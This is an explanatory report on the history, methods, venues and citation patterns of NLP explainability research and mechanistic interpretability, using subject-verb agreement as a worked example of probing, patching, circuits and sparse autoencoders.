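# The separation between NLP explainability research and mechanistic interpretability

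## The two communities and their methods

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and translation systems, are particularly hard to interpret. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the model produced one word and not another. Two groups of researchers work on this problem. One developed within natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The other came out of research on vision models and the AI safety movement, and its work is called "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 while at OpenAI.

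The two groups now study the same models, often with the same techniques, but for several years many members of each knew little about the other's work. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that this division leads to duplicated research and limits what the groups learn from each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP community, which may affect how they describe mechanistic interpretability researchers.

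Researchers in the NLP explainability community have close ties to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and to BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language that first met in 2018. Many of them care about language for its own sake. They use tools from linguistics and automata theory to study which parts of grammar and meaning a model has learned from text. They typically publish conference papers with accompanying datasets. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) contributed about 1.35 million small grammar problems made from Wikipedia text. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) released ten tests of what a sentence's vector encodes, each with 100,000 training sentences.

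The mechanistic interpretability community consists of people who entered the field through circuit analysis (tracing a behaviour to particular parts of a network) or through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models could pose an existential risk and that deeper understanding might reduce it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, smaller organisations such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and universities. They hope to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, edit a model's internal mechanisms and predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*,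 distinguish the approach by this safety motive and by its ambition to give a complete account of a network's computation, if possible one as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers typically produce a diagram of a circuit or a catalogue of the concepts they have found in a model's activations.

### One sentence as a test case

Both communities have studied subject-verb agreement in English, which makes it a useful example for explaining their methods. A language model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" assigns a probability to every possible next word. The verb has to agree with "keys", so it should be "are" rather than "is". But the singular noun "cabinet" comes directly before the verb. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor, and a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is".

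Linzen and colleagues used the sentence to test LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. A network they trained directly to predict the verb's number was wrong on only 0.83% of their Wikipedia examples, but on between 5% and 7% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases. Later models do much better. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". It got both members of the pair right 94.8% of the time, though how it does so remains an open question.

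Pythia-1b, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens (here, one per word), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the sentence to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of simple units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the same running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here "cabinet", into probabilities for the next token. Pythia-1b has 16 layers, with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons in each.

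The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the vector at one position in one layer is a hidden state. Since plural number enters at "keys" and the prediction happens three words later, at least one attention head has to carry it across. To measure the outcome, researchers usually take a difference of logarithms:

m = log p(are) − log p(is)

A positive m means that "are" is more probable. The last tool is the gradient, which is how fast m would change if a given number in the network changed slightly. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the activations.

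### What each method measures

With **attribution**, a researcher asks which word mattered. The simplest version multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of m with respect to it, which gives one score per word. On the test sentence a grammarian would hope for a high score on "keys" and little on "cabinet". Raw gradients can jump about under tiny changes to the input, so integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, averages them along a straight path from a neutral reference input x′ to the real input x:

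score of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂m/∂xᵢ along the path)

The scores of all the words then add up to the difference between m on the real input and m on the reference. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) covers sentences such as "The keys on the table". *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) uses another attribution method, contextual decomposition, which splits a model's output into the share due to chosen words and the remainder. Its subtitle refers to "default reasoning" in how an LSTM assigns number. Any such score may seem plausible to a reader without being faithful to the model's computation.

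A **probe** instead tests whether one can read the subject's number, singular or plural, from a hidden state. The researcher freezes the model, collects the hidden state at "cabinet" and at the same point in many other sentences, and labels each one by the number of its subject. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the hidden-state vector h. In the simplest case, it computes the probability of "plural" as σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the hidden state contains the information in a readable form, though the model may not use it.

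One of the ten tests from Conneau and colleagues is to predict this property, the number of the main subject, using a test set whose subject nouns do not appear in the training set. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran probes on an LSTM word by word. On the upper layer's hidden state, average accuracy was 90% for sentences where the LSTM went on to favour the correct verb and 62% where it favoured the wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes therefore detected grammatical number in the hidden state and also made more errors on the sentences the LSTM got wrong.

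**Activation patching** replaces reading with intervention. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" and overwrites one activation with the stored value. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of patching an activation a as

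effect(a) = m(keys sentence, with a taken from the key sentence) − m(keys sentence)

If m swings from positive to negative, the number signal passes through the patched spot. Patching every spot in turn maps the signal's route. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) maps this route in Google's Gemma 2B, using slightly longer sentences. In early layers the signal sits at the subject noun. Around layer 13 it moves to the last position, and one attention head there, head 7, has the largest effect. That head writes number along a single direction in the residual stream, and a handful of later neurons respond to it. The researchers then added the direction they had found in English while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural Spanish verbs.

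Each patch needs its own run of the model, so testing tens of thousands of components takes a lot of compute. *Attribution patching* estimates the results for the whole network with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient of m with respect to each activation by the difference between the stored value and the current one. The formula resembles the gradient score for input words, but it scores internal components instead.

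Researchers can also remove a component instead of swapping its value, a method called *ablation*. The obvious way is to set the component to zero, but in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network rely on the component's usual level. They used its average over related sentences instead. In the test case, averaging over singular and plural subjects removes the signal for grammatical number and keeps the constant part of the activation.

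A **circuit** is what a researcher hopes to have at the end of all this patching and ablating. Wang and colleagues define it by treating the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges; a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The one that Yao and colleagues extracted for agreement in Pythia-1b is small, at 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject noun and respond strongly when it is plural. The head carries the signal to the final position, where the other eight neurons act on the choice of verb, some of them in favour of the correct form and some against it. (The head happens to be number 7 in layer 13, as in Gemma 2B. The models are unrelated and the match is a coincidence.)

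Yao and colleagues measure how much of the behaviour this circuit accounts for. On the test pairs, the intact model favours the correct verb by 3.48 on the log scale, which makes it roughly 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Replacing the whole circuit with average values cuts this margin to 0.76, a 78% loss that they call the circuit's necessity. To measure sufficiency, they swap in the circuit's values from the partner sentence, which moves the margin to −2.29, 83% of the way to a complete reversal at −3.48. Both percentages are high for so few parts. But the researchers chose some of the neurons by hand, and they do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

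**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) address a difficulty with neurons as units of explanation. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mention one in an image classifier that fires for lipstick and for wild boars. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

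x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

The directions v are called latents ("features" in many papers), the coefficients f measure how strongly each latent is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and forces nearly all the coefficients to zero, so that only a few active latents represent each vector. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary with 64 times as many latents as the vector had entries.

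On the test sentence, the researcher looks for a latent that is active at "keys" and inactive at "key". Solinsky and Pakhomov found several in Pythia-70M, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1b, including latents for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". When they removed these from the hidden states of plural subjects, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the corresponding singular latents had weaker effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plural and leaves singular unmarked. The subject neurons in the Pythia-1b circuit show the same asymmetry, responding to singular nouns about as much as to words that are not nouns. This may be the same default that researchers found in an LSTM seven years earlier using contextual decomposition.

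Researchers also build circuits from SAE latents. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues explained most of the agreement behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes, counting latents and error terms, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1b suggests that this gap is partly due to the method used to find the neurons, though the models and the scoring differ.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

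Going by the methods alone, one would expect the word "mechanistic" to separate patching and circuits from attribution and probes. Sometimes it does. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate representations. Some researchers demand more, namely an unbroken causal path from input to output, which most early mechanistic work does not supply.
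- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations, with or without a causal claim.
- **Narrow cultural:** research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community. The test is biographical. A paper belongs here if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research in AI, above all on language models.

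One example of NLP explainability research is the set of probing tests by Conneau and colleagues, who worked at Facebook AI Research and the University of Le Mans. In mechanistic interpretability, the best-known circuit paper is by Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research. It explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traces the behaviour to 26 attention heads.

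| Meaning | Probing paper: Conneau and colleagues | Circuit paper: Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No: it reads vectors without intervening | Yes |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes |

The two narrow meanings of "mechanistic" classify this pair of papers the same way, but they classify some other papers differently. Giulianelli and colleagues read grammatical number from the LSTM's states, then altered those states, and the LSTM's choice of verbs improved. That is a causal intervention on an intermediate representation, so the paper has a good claim to be mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. But it appeared two years before the label existed, and its authors were not part of the community that later adopted it. Some papers have ties to both communities. For example, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP,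 co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

The broad cultural use has meanwhile become common. Solinsky and Pakhomov treat mechanistic interpretability as another name for explainable AI. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the core NLP journal *Computational Linguistics*, has the term in its subtitle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes work from the 1980s in the field's history. Because the broad use no longer distinguishes the two communities, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" from here on in its narrow cultural sense, to refer to a group of people and their work. When the report discusses a technique, it names that technique.

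## How the two communities formed and where they publish

The NLP explainability community formed first, within an established academic field. Its members began publishing close analyses of language networks in 2016, including the agreement study by Linzen and colleagues. Most of these analyses were of recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. Researchers had already studied language networks before the deep learning boom, as *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) notes.

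According to Belinkov and Glass, engineers used to build NLP systems around linguistic concepts, which they supplied as features. Neural networks did not need these features, and some researchers objected to abandoning the linguistics. In much of the new analysis, researchers wanted to find out whether the networks had learned these concepts on their own. Subject-verb agreement was a good test case because nobody had programmed the rule into an LSTM.

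In autumn 2018, three of these researchers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, ran the first BlackboxNLP workshop alongside EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), their report on the workshop, records 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. The organisers had hoped to attract people who drew on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning.

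Transformers were by then replacing recurrent networks at the top of the NLP rankings, and many people wanted to know how they worked. So many papers analysed BERT, an early Google transformer, that people nicknamed the literature "Bertology". In July 2020 the ACL conference added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" to its main programme. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many researchers in the area had previously struggled to find an audience.

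### Circuits in vision models

The mechanistic interpretability community grew out of an essay that a team at OpenAI published four months before the ACL track opened. The essay was about images, as was much of machine learning research at the time. Saphra went through the proceedings of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

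Researchers usually interpreted image classifiers with saliency maps, which apply attribution to pixels instead of words. From 2016 onwards, a series of papers cast doubt on these maps. Chris Olah was then at Google Brain. In 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalls a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps and told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah was trying to find out how a network's weights map to algorithms, and he called this mechanistic interpretability because he wanted a name that would get such people to reconsider his work.

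*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study. Its main example is a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier ones find short pieces of curve along the same arc. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. In one, they set all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the algorithm and get neurons that behave much like the originals. They compare their standards of evidence to those of neuroscience, and their ambitions to those of early cell biology.

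*Zoom In* only partly supports Olah's account of the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the phrase "mechanistic implementations of neurons" from a note on who did what, which dates his first attempts to 2018. Saliency maps are not part of the essay's argument. Olah and colleagues instead contrast their approach with research that looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. The story about saliency therefore rests on Olah's recollection several years later, though it fits the mood of the field in 2018 and he is the best witness to his own reasons.

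The form of publication was also unusual. *Zoom In* opened a series in the online journal *Distill*. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes the series as a living document that might gain authors as it grew. Readers could report mistakes on the code-sharing site GitHub and join the project's Slack channel. Olah had already presented the ideas at a visualisation workshop, two machine learning institutes and a neuroscience centre. None of these talks was for an NLP audience, which is to be expected for a project on vision.

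### The move to language

Articles in the Circuits thread appeared until April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic. By that time, the success of GPT-3 had made language models the obvious thing to study. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave mechanistic interpretability its first explicit definition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wanted to reverse-engineer a transformer as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

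"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" began with toy transformers that had no MLPs and at most two layers of attention. In models this simple, the whole computation can be rewritten as a sum of paths from input to output, and each path can be studied separately.

Elhage and colleagues found what they named induction heads in the two-layer models. Suppose the text contains "A B" and later "A" again. A head in the first layer records, at the position of "B", that "A" came just before it. At the second "A", a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues also saw induction heads in large models, where the heads seemed important to how a model picks up patterns from its prompt.

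### Forums, money and the case against publishing

Anthropic put the paper on its own website together with a set of YouTube videos. The writer of a LessWrong post, *Transformer Circuits*, called the format "interestingly novel". In academic NLP it would have been stranger still. Until about mid-2023, Saphra and Wiegreffe report, the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its research in four kinds of place:

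- blogs;
- LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI safety;
- Discord and Slack;
- invitation-only workshops, such as one at MIT in 2023.

Researchers rarely posted findings on the preprint server arXiv or sent them to academic venues.

When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) surveyed the literature for *Unboxing the Black Box*, they found 960 publications from 2024 on "interpretable machine learning" in the Web of Science database and 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". Part of the gap exists because many relevant papers do not use the newer term, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also point out that research databases do not list blog and forum posts. An NLP researcher who looked for related work in the usual places in 2022 would have missed most of what the other community was doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect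 that people on the forums, for their part, saw no NLP researchers there and may have wrongly concluded that they were not interested.

Since 2021, outsiders have commonly entered mechanistic interpretability through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS). Funding came from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause human extinction. Saphra and Wiegreffe count Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders and put the total in the millions of dollars. Student societies at some elite universities discuss existential risk and interpretability over free meals.

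Newcomers learned different histories of the field depending on which guide they read. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability begin their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, by which time the BlackboxNLP workshop had met four times. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, begins his short history of the field with the old belief that neural networks were inscrutable, then introduces Olah as one of the first to study them systematically. He admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view.

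Some people in AI alignment were reluctant to publish interpretability research in journals because they thought it could advance dangerous capabilities. Researchers who learn how a network works may also learn how to build a more powerful one, and any company can use a published insight to do the same. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 forum post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan titled "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?" Others in the same circles wanted more contact with academics.

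The argument may have kept an unknown number of findings private. It does not explain why so much of the research appeared on LessWrong, since a company can read a public forum as easily as a conference paper. It also did not stop Chan from publishing a paper on "grokking" with Neel Nanda and others at the 2023 ICLR conference. In grokking, a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Researchers seem more likely to have used the forums out of habit and because their audience was there. Nanda, who had worked on the Anthropic paper and became one of the community's leading figures, wrote that adapting his grokking research to academic interests and language had taken "a bunch of effort". He hoped that adapting it would win the field more attention from academics.

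ICLR also accepted the GPT-2 circuit paper by Wang and colleagues that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this is when the community arrived at academic conferences.

### Did the newcomers continue existing work?

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. In computer vision, they argue, circuit analysis differed from the dominant method, saliency. The mechanistic interpretability community still saw itself as different when it moved to language models, but saliency had never dominated NLP. Researchers there occasionally borrowed it, and otherwise relied on probes, attention patterns, the geometry of word vectors and the study of individual neurons, sometimes with causal tests. The newcomers' goals and methods directly continued this research, although they brought a different culture.

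The NLP documents support the part about saliency. In their report on the first workshop, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen describe research on the inner workings of networks and the knowledge they acquire. Researchers in either group could have used the phrase "inner workings" in 2018. Belinkov and Glass open their survey by asking what linguistic information a network captures.

In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in GPT models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of them presented at BlackboxNLP. Both came out before anyone from the Circuits thread had published on transformers. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not the paper he credited with it, which shows how little the label had to do with the method by 2022.

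Elhage and colleagues engage with earlier NLP research, contrary to Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that the movement entered NLP "without engaging the existing community". They describe their work as following the lead of earlier papers on attention heads. They also use their framework to explain when the criticism that attention patterns make poor explanations applies. A head acting alone is easy to interpret, they argue, but heads that feed into one another can mislead. They admit that they cannot do justice to Bertology, refer readers to a review of it, and say that most of their mathematical observations are not new. The people they thank include Samuel Bowman, who had a paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop and had co-written a study of whether BERT's attention heads track syntax.

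The mechanistic interpretability community's first major paper on language models was written with knowledge of NLP explainability research and after talking to at least one person in that field. The complaint fits better if it is about venues, because the paper did not go to an NLP conference, where researchers who had spent years on attention heads would have reviewed it.

Aims are harder to judge. Elhage and colleagues say the largest difference between their work and earlier research on attention heads was the goal. They wanted a complete mechanistic account, while the earlier research described attention patterns empirically. These goals do differ, since a researcher who asks whether a model has learned grammatical number can stop once the answer is yes, but someone who wants a complete account must also explain what every part of the model does with that information.

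The early results fell well short of source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that induction heads explain only one step between input and output, and don't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern in the first place. They grant that explaining how two heads work together went beyond earlier efforts to describe heads one at a time. Their claim of continuity with earlier NLP work is therefore strong for methods and weaker for aims. The mechanistic interpretability community had more ambitious aims than its predecessors, for safety reasons that hardly figured in NLP, but pursued them with largely familiar tools.

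In a later history, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe two communities that developed separately, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for this, so their account is not independent evidence. They add that AI safety was the goal of both groups, which does not fit the linguistic aims Belinkov and Glass described in 2018.

### Attempts to bring the groups together

Once mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to the workshop and to the interpretability tracks at NLP conferences, even if they disagreed with other approaches. The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023 then held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and invited people from that community to take part.

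Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda conceded to his workshop hosts that mechanistic interpretability researchers had started sending papers to general machine learning conferences, but not to the specialised NLP venues with the same objectives. Nanda was something of an exception, since the workshop's proceedings include a paper of his on how a sequence model represents the state of its world.

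ACL's rules on preprints were one obstacle. Critics complained that they made it harder for junior researchers to post and publicise their papers than for colleagues who submitted to machine learning conferences. This gave people who were used to posting results immediately a good reason to go elsewhere. ACL has since changed its policy, and by late 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe no longer considered it a deterrent. Yet they still wrote in their slides for BlackboxNLP 2024 that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended, "despite outreach". One conference season is a short time for habits to change, but the preprint rules were probably not the main obstacle.

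The mechanistic interpretability community built its own workshops. The first at a major conference took place at ICML in 2024. Its panel was mixed, with Naomi Saphra, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Atticus Geiger, whose early patching work had appeared at BlackboxNLP. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third. The third was due to meet in Seoul in July 2026.

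Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned it around a dispute between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" researchers. Ambitious researchers still hope to fully reverse-engineer networks. Pragmatic researchers will use any technique that uses a model's internals to explain or predict its behavior, which makes their work similar to what NLP researchers have done since 2016.

### How far the venues have merged by 2026

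The two communities' subject matter has largely merged. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists saliency and attribution, mechanistic interpretability and probing among its topics. The organisers of the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, NEMI (2026), invite research on circuits, probes and feature attribution, which includes studies of which words a model relies on, although Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the field from such work.

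BlackboxNLP has adopted some of the mechanistic interpretability community's projects and customs. Its 2025 shared task used MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods. BlackboxNLP 2026, planned for October in Budapest, has a Discord server and a reproducibility challenge in which participants recheck published interpretability results. Of the seven works the organisers list as background, two are LessWrong posts, one of them co-written by Nanda. Five years earlier, few NLP researchers would have cited a LessWrong post in a call for papers.

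Researchers have also crossed between the two communities, though more visibly in one direction. At the INTERPLAY workshop in October 2025, the NLP researcher John Hewitt, known for his work on probes, gave a talk called "Interplay research is alignment research with a big bet". The survey by Mueller and colleagues has thirteen authors, including Belinkov and Samuel Marks, who had already written together about sparse feature circuits. The 2024 preprint was subtitled "A history, survey, and theoretical grounding of causal interpretability". The version published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026 was instead subtitled as a survey of "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP".

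NLP researchers have practical reasons to call their work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students want to work on it and funders want to pay for it. Adopting the label lets researchers reach both without changing methods. Nanda noticed the shift in 2024 and welcomed it, remarking that many people who now used the term seemed to have no connection to effective altruism. Vision, meanwhile, has become neglected. When organisers sought funding on Manifund for *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, they argued that interpretability research was moving to language models and leaving a gap.

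The venues remain separate. BlackboxNLP meets at NLP conferences and publishes full papers in the ACL's archive. According to its proceedings, it had 99 submissions in 2025 and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, which it does not archive. The ICML workshop meets at a machine learning conference and publishes no proceedings. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), its organisers welcome papers already accepted at the main conference or under review elsewhere. BlackboxNLP also permits double submission if the other venue does, and its 2026 deadline fell about a week after the ICML workshop in Seoul. An author could therefore present a paper at the ICML workshop in July and submit it to BlackboxNLP the same month, though neither workshop's programme shows how many did.

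It is also hard to tell from programmes and papers who had read what. Elhage and colleagues cited NLP literature and thanked Bowman, so they knew of the field and had some contact with it, but this doesn't show how closely they had studied the work or whether it changed their plans. A forum post without references is even harder to interpret, because its author may never have heard of BlackboxNLP or may have known the relevant papers and not bothered to cite them. The same uncertainty applies to NLP researchers who did not cite the Circuits thread. The evidence that many of them were unaware of the community growing on the forums is the word of Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are well placed to know.

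## What citation counts and surveys show

Citation records could in principle test what Saphra and Wiegreffe report from experience, since two communities that rarely read each other's work should also rarely cite it. But the largest citation study of interpretability in NLP, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), was designed to find out whether anyone outside interpretability research used its results. Critics had complained that such research seldom helps people build better models and so has little effect on the rest of NLP.

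### Who cites interpretability papers in NLP

Mosbach and colleagues began with the 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023. They used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect the works these papers cite and the works that cite them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

They then sorted the papers by track, the subject heading under which authors submit to a conference. For ACL and EMNLP papers, they got the tracks from the organisers' records, including the interpretability track that began in 2020. For all other papers, they trained a classifier to guess the track from the title and abstract. It reached a modest F1 score of 0.61 out of 1. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct and the share of relevant papers found. Many papers would suit more than one track, and these accounted for most of the errors the researchers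 checked.

The interpretability track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed in both years. Some of the growth may come from relabelling, because Mosbach and colleagues counted a new EMNLP 2023 track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability.

To compare tracks, they used the Citation Success Index. Average citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers collect a large share of all citations. The index instead compares papers in pairs:

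CSI(A, B) = probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B

Suppose the three papers in group A have 2, 5 and 9 citations and the three in group B have 1, 4 and 100. Group B has a far higher average because of one paper, but the paper from A has more citations in five of the nine possible pairings, so the index is 56%. For papers published in 2023, the index for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1%, which is the chance that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random machine translation paper. An index of 50% would mean no difference, so the advantage is real but small. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

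According to the classifier, most of the citations came from outside the track. But when two of the researchers annotated 556 papers by hand, they found that the classifier had recognised only 42% of the interpretability papers among them, though it had not wrongly given the label to any others. Mosbach and colleagues regard this as a cautious error that makes their positive results conservative. However, it inflates this particular result, because citations in the interpretability papers that the classifier misses are counted as coming from outside.

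The finding also holds when the count includes only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks were known rather than guessed. Interpretability papers had 2,283 citations from this group, and 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. The track accounts for only about 7% of the papers with a known track, so interpretability researchers cite one another roughly five times as much as they would if everyone in NLP cited the track equally. This is normal for a specialism, and interpretability was near the middle of the tracks in how much its papers cited one another.

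Other tracks varied in how often they cited interpretability papers, which made up 11.2% of references in the track on large language models and 1.3% in sentiment analysis. The interpretability track ranked second, after large language models, in betweenness centrality, which measures how often a track's papers lie on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers.

A citation may be only a courtesy, so Mosbach and colleagues also looked at citations that Semantic Scholar marks as "highly influential". Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, explain that the label depends on simple signs, such as the phrase "build upon" or a mention of a table or figure in the citing sentence. Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers outside the track with such a citation to one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these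 proposed new methods, for example for reducing bias, which is evidence against the complaint that nobody builds on this research. Yet among the 50 most cited papers outside the track, 28 had no highly influential citation to any interpretability paper. Many of these 50 introduced popular models and datasets, and their authors seem to have known about interpretability research without depending on it.

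### What NLP researchers said

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all of them (133) called interpretability research important. Most thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible.

Respondents who worked on interpretability were more likely than others to say that it gave them research ideas (91% against 60%) and that it changed their view of what models can do (77% against 65%). Yet they rated its effect on the progress of NLP lower than outsiders did, as did people who read a lot of it or often used its concepts. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders know the average paper, while outsiders mostly come across the famous ones. They also deliberately left "progress" undefined, so the groups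 may have understood it differently.

Selection could also explain some of the gap. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and outsiders who spend 12 minutes answering questions about the specialism probably like it more than most outsiders do. The sample was also junior, with 57 doctoral students and five full professors. The 133 out of 138 is therefore weak evidence about NLP as a whole. The lower ratings from insiders are harder to attribute to enthusiasm for the subject.

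When asked what the research lacked, a quarter of those who answered said a unified, big-picture understanding, and one in ten said agreement on which methods to trust.

Survey respondents could list papers that had influenced their own work, and 29 papers came up more than once. Mosbach and colleagues classified seven of these as involving probing, five as involving attribution and five as involving mechanistic interpretability. Some people in NLP had evidently read circuit research by spring 2024 and found it useful. But the list is small, and it cannot show whether mechanistic interpretability researchers were reading NLP papers.

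### Counts from the wider field

In her 2021 essay *Against Monodomainism*, Naomi Saphra compares the presence of vision and language research at ICML 2020. She searched Google Scholar and found 541 ICML papers that cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and 169 that cited ACL or its sister conferences. The gap was wider for datasets, with MNIST, a small collection of images, appearing in 264 papers and two standard collections of text in only 16 between them. At COLT, a conference on learning theory, the counts since 2017 were 23 papers for vision and 13 for language.

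Saphra's counts cover all of machine learning, but vision also leads NLP within explainability research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a Google language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences of 2023 and 2024. Vision applications appeared in 46% of the papers and NLP applications in 26%. Mechanistic interpretability was a topic in 19% and feature attribution in 18%. The one-point difference means little, because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. But within four years of being named, mechanistic interpretability had become about as common as feature attribution at these conferences. Some papers covered both topics, and the researchers did not examine whether people working on one topic cited those working on the other.

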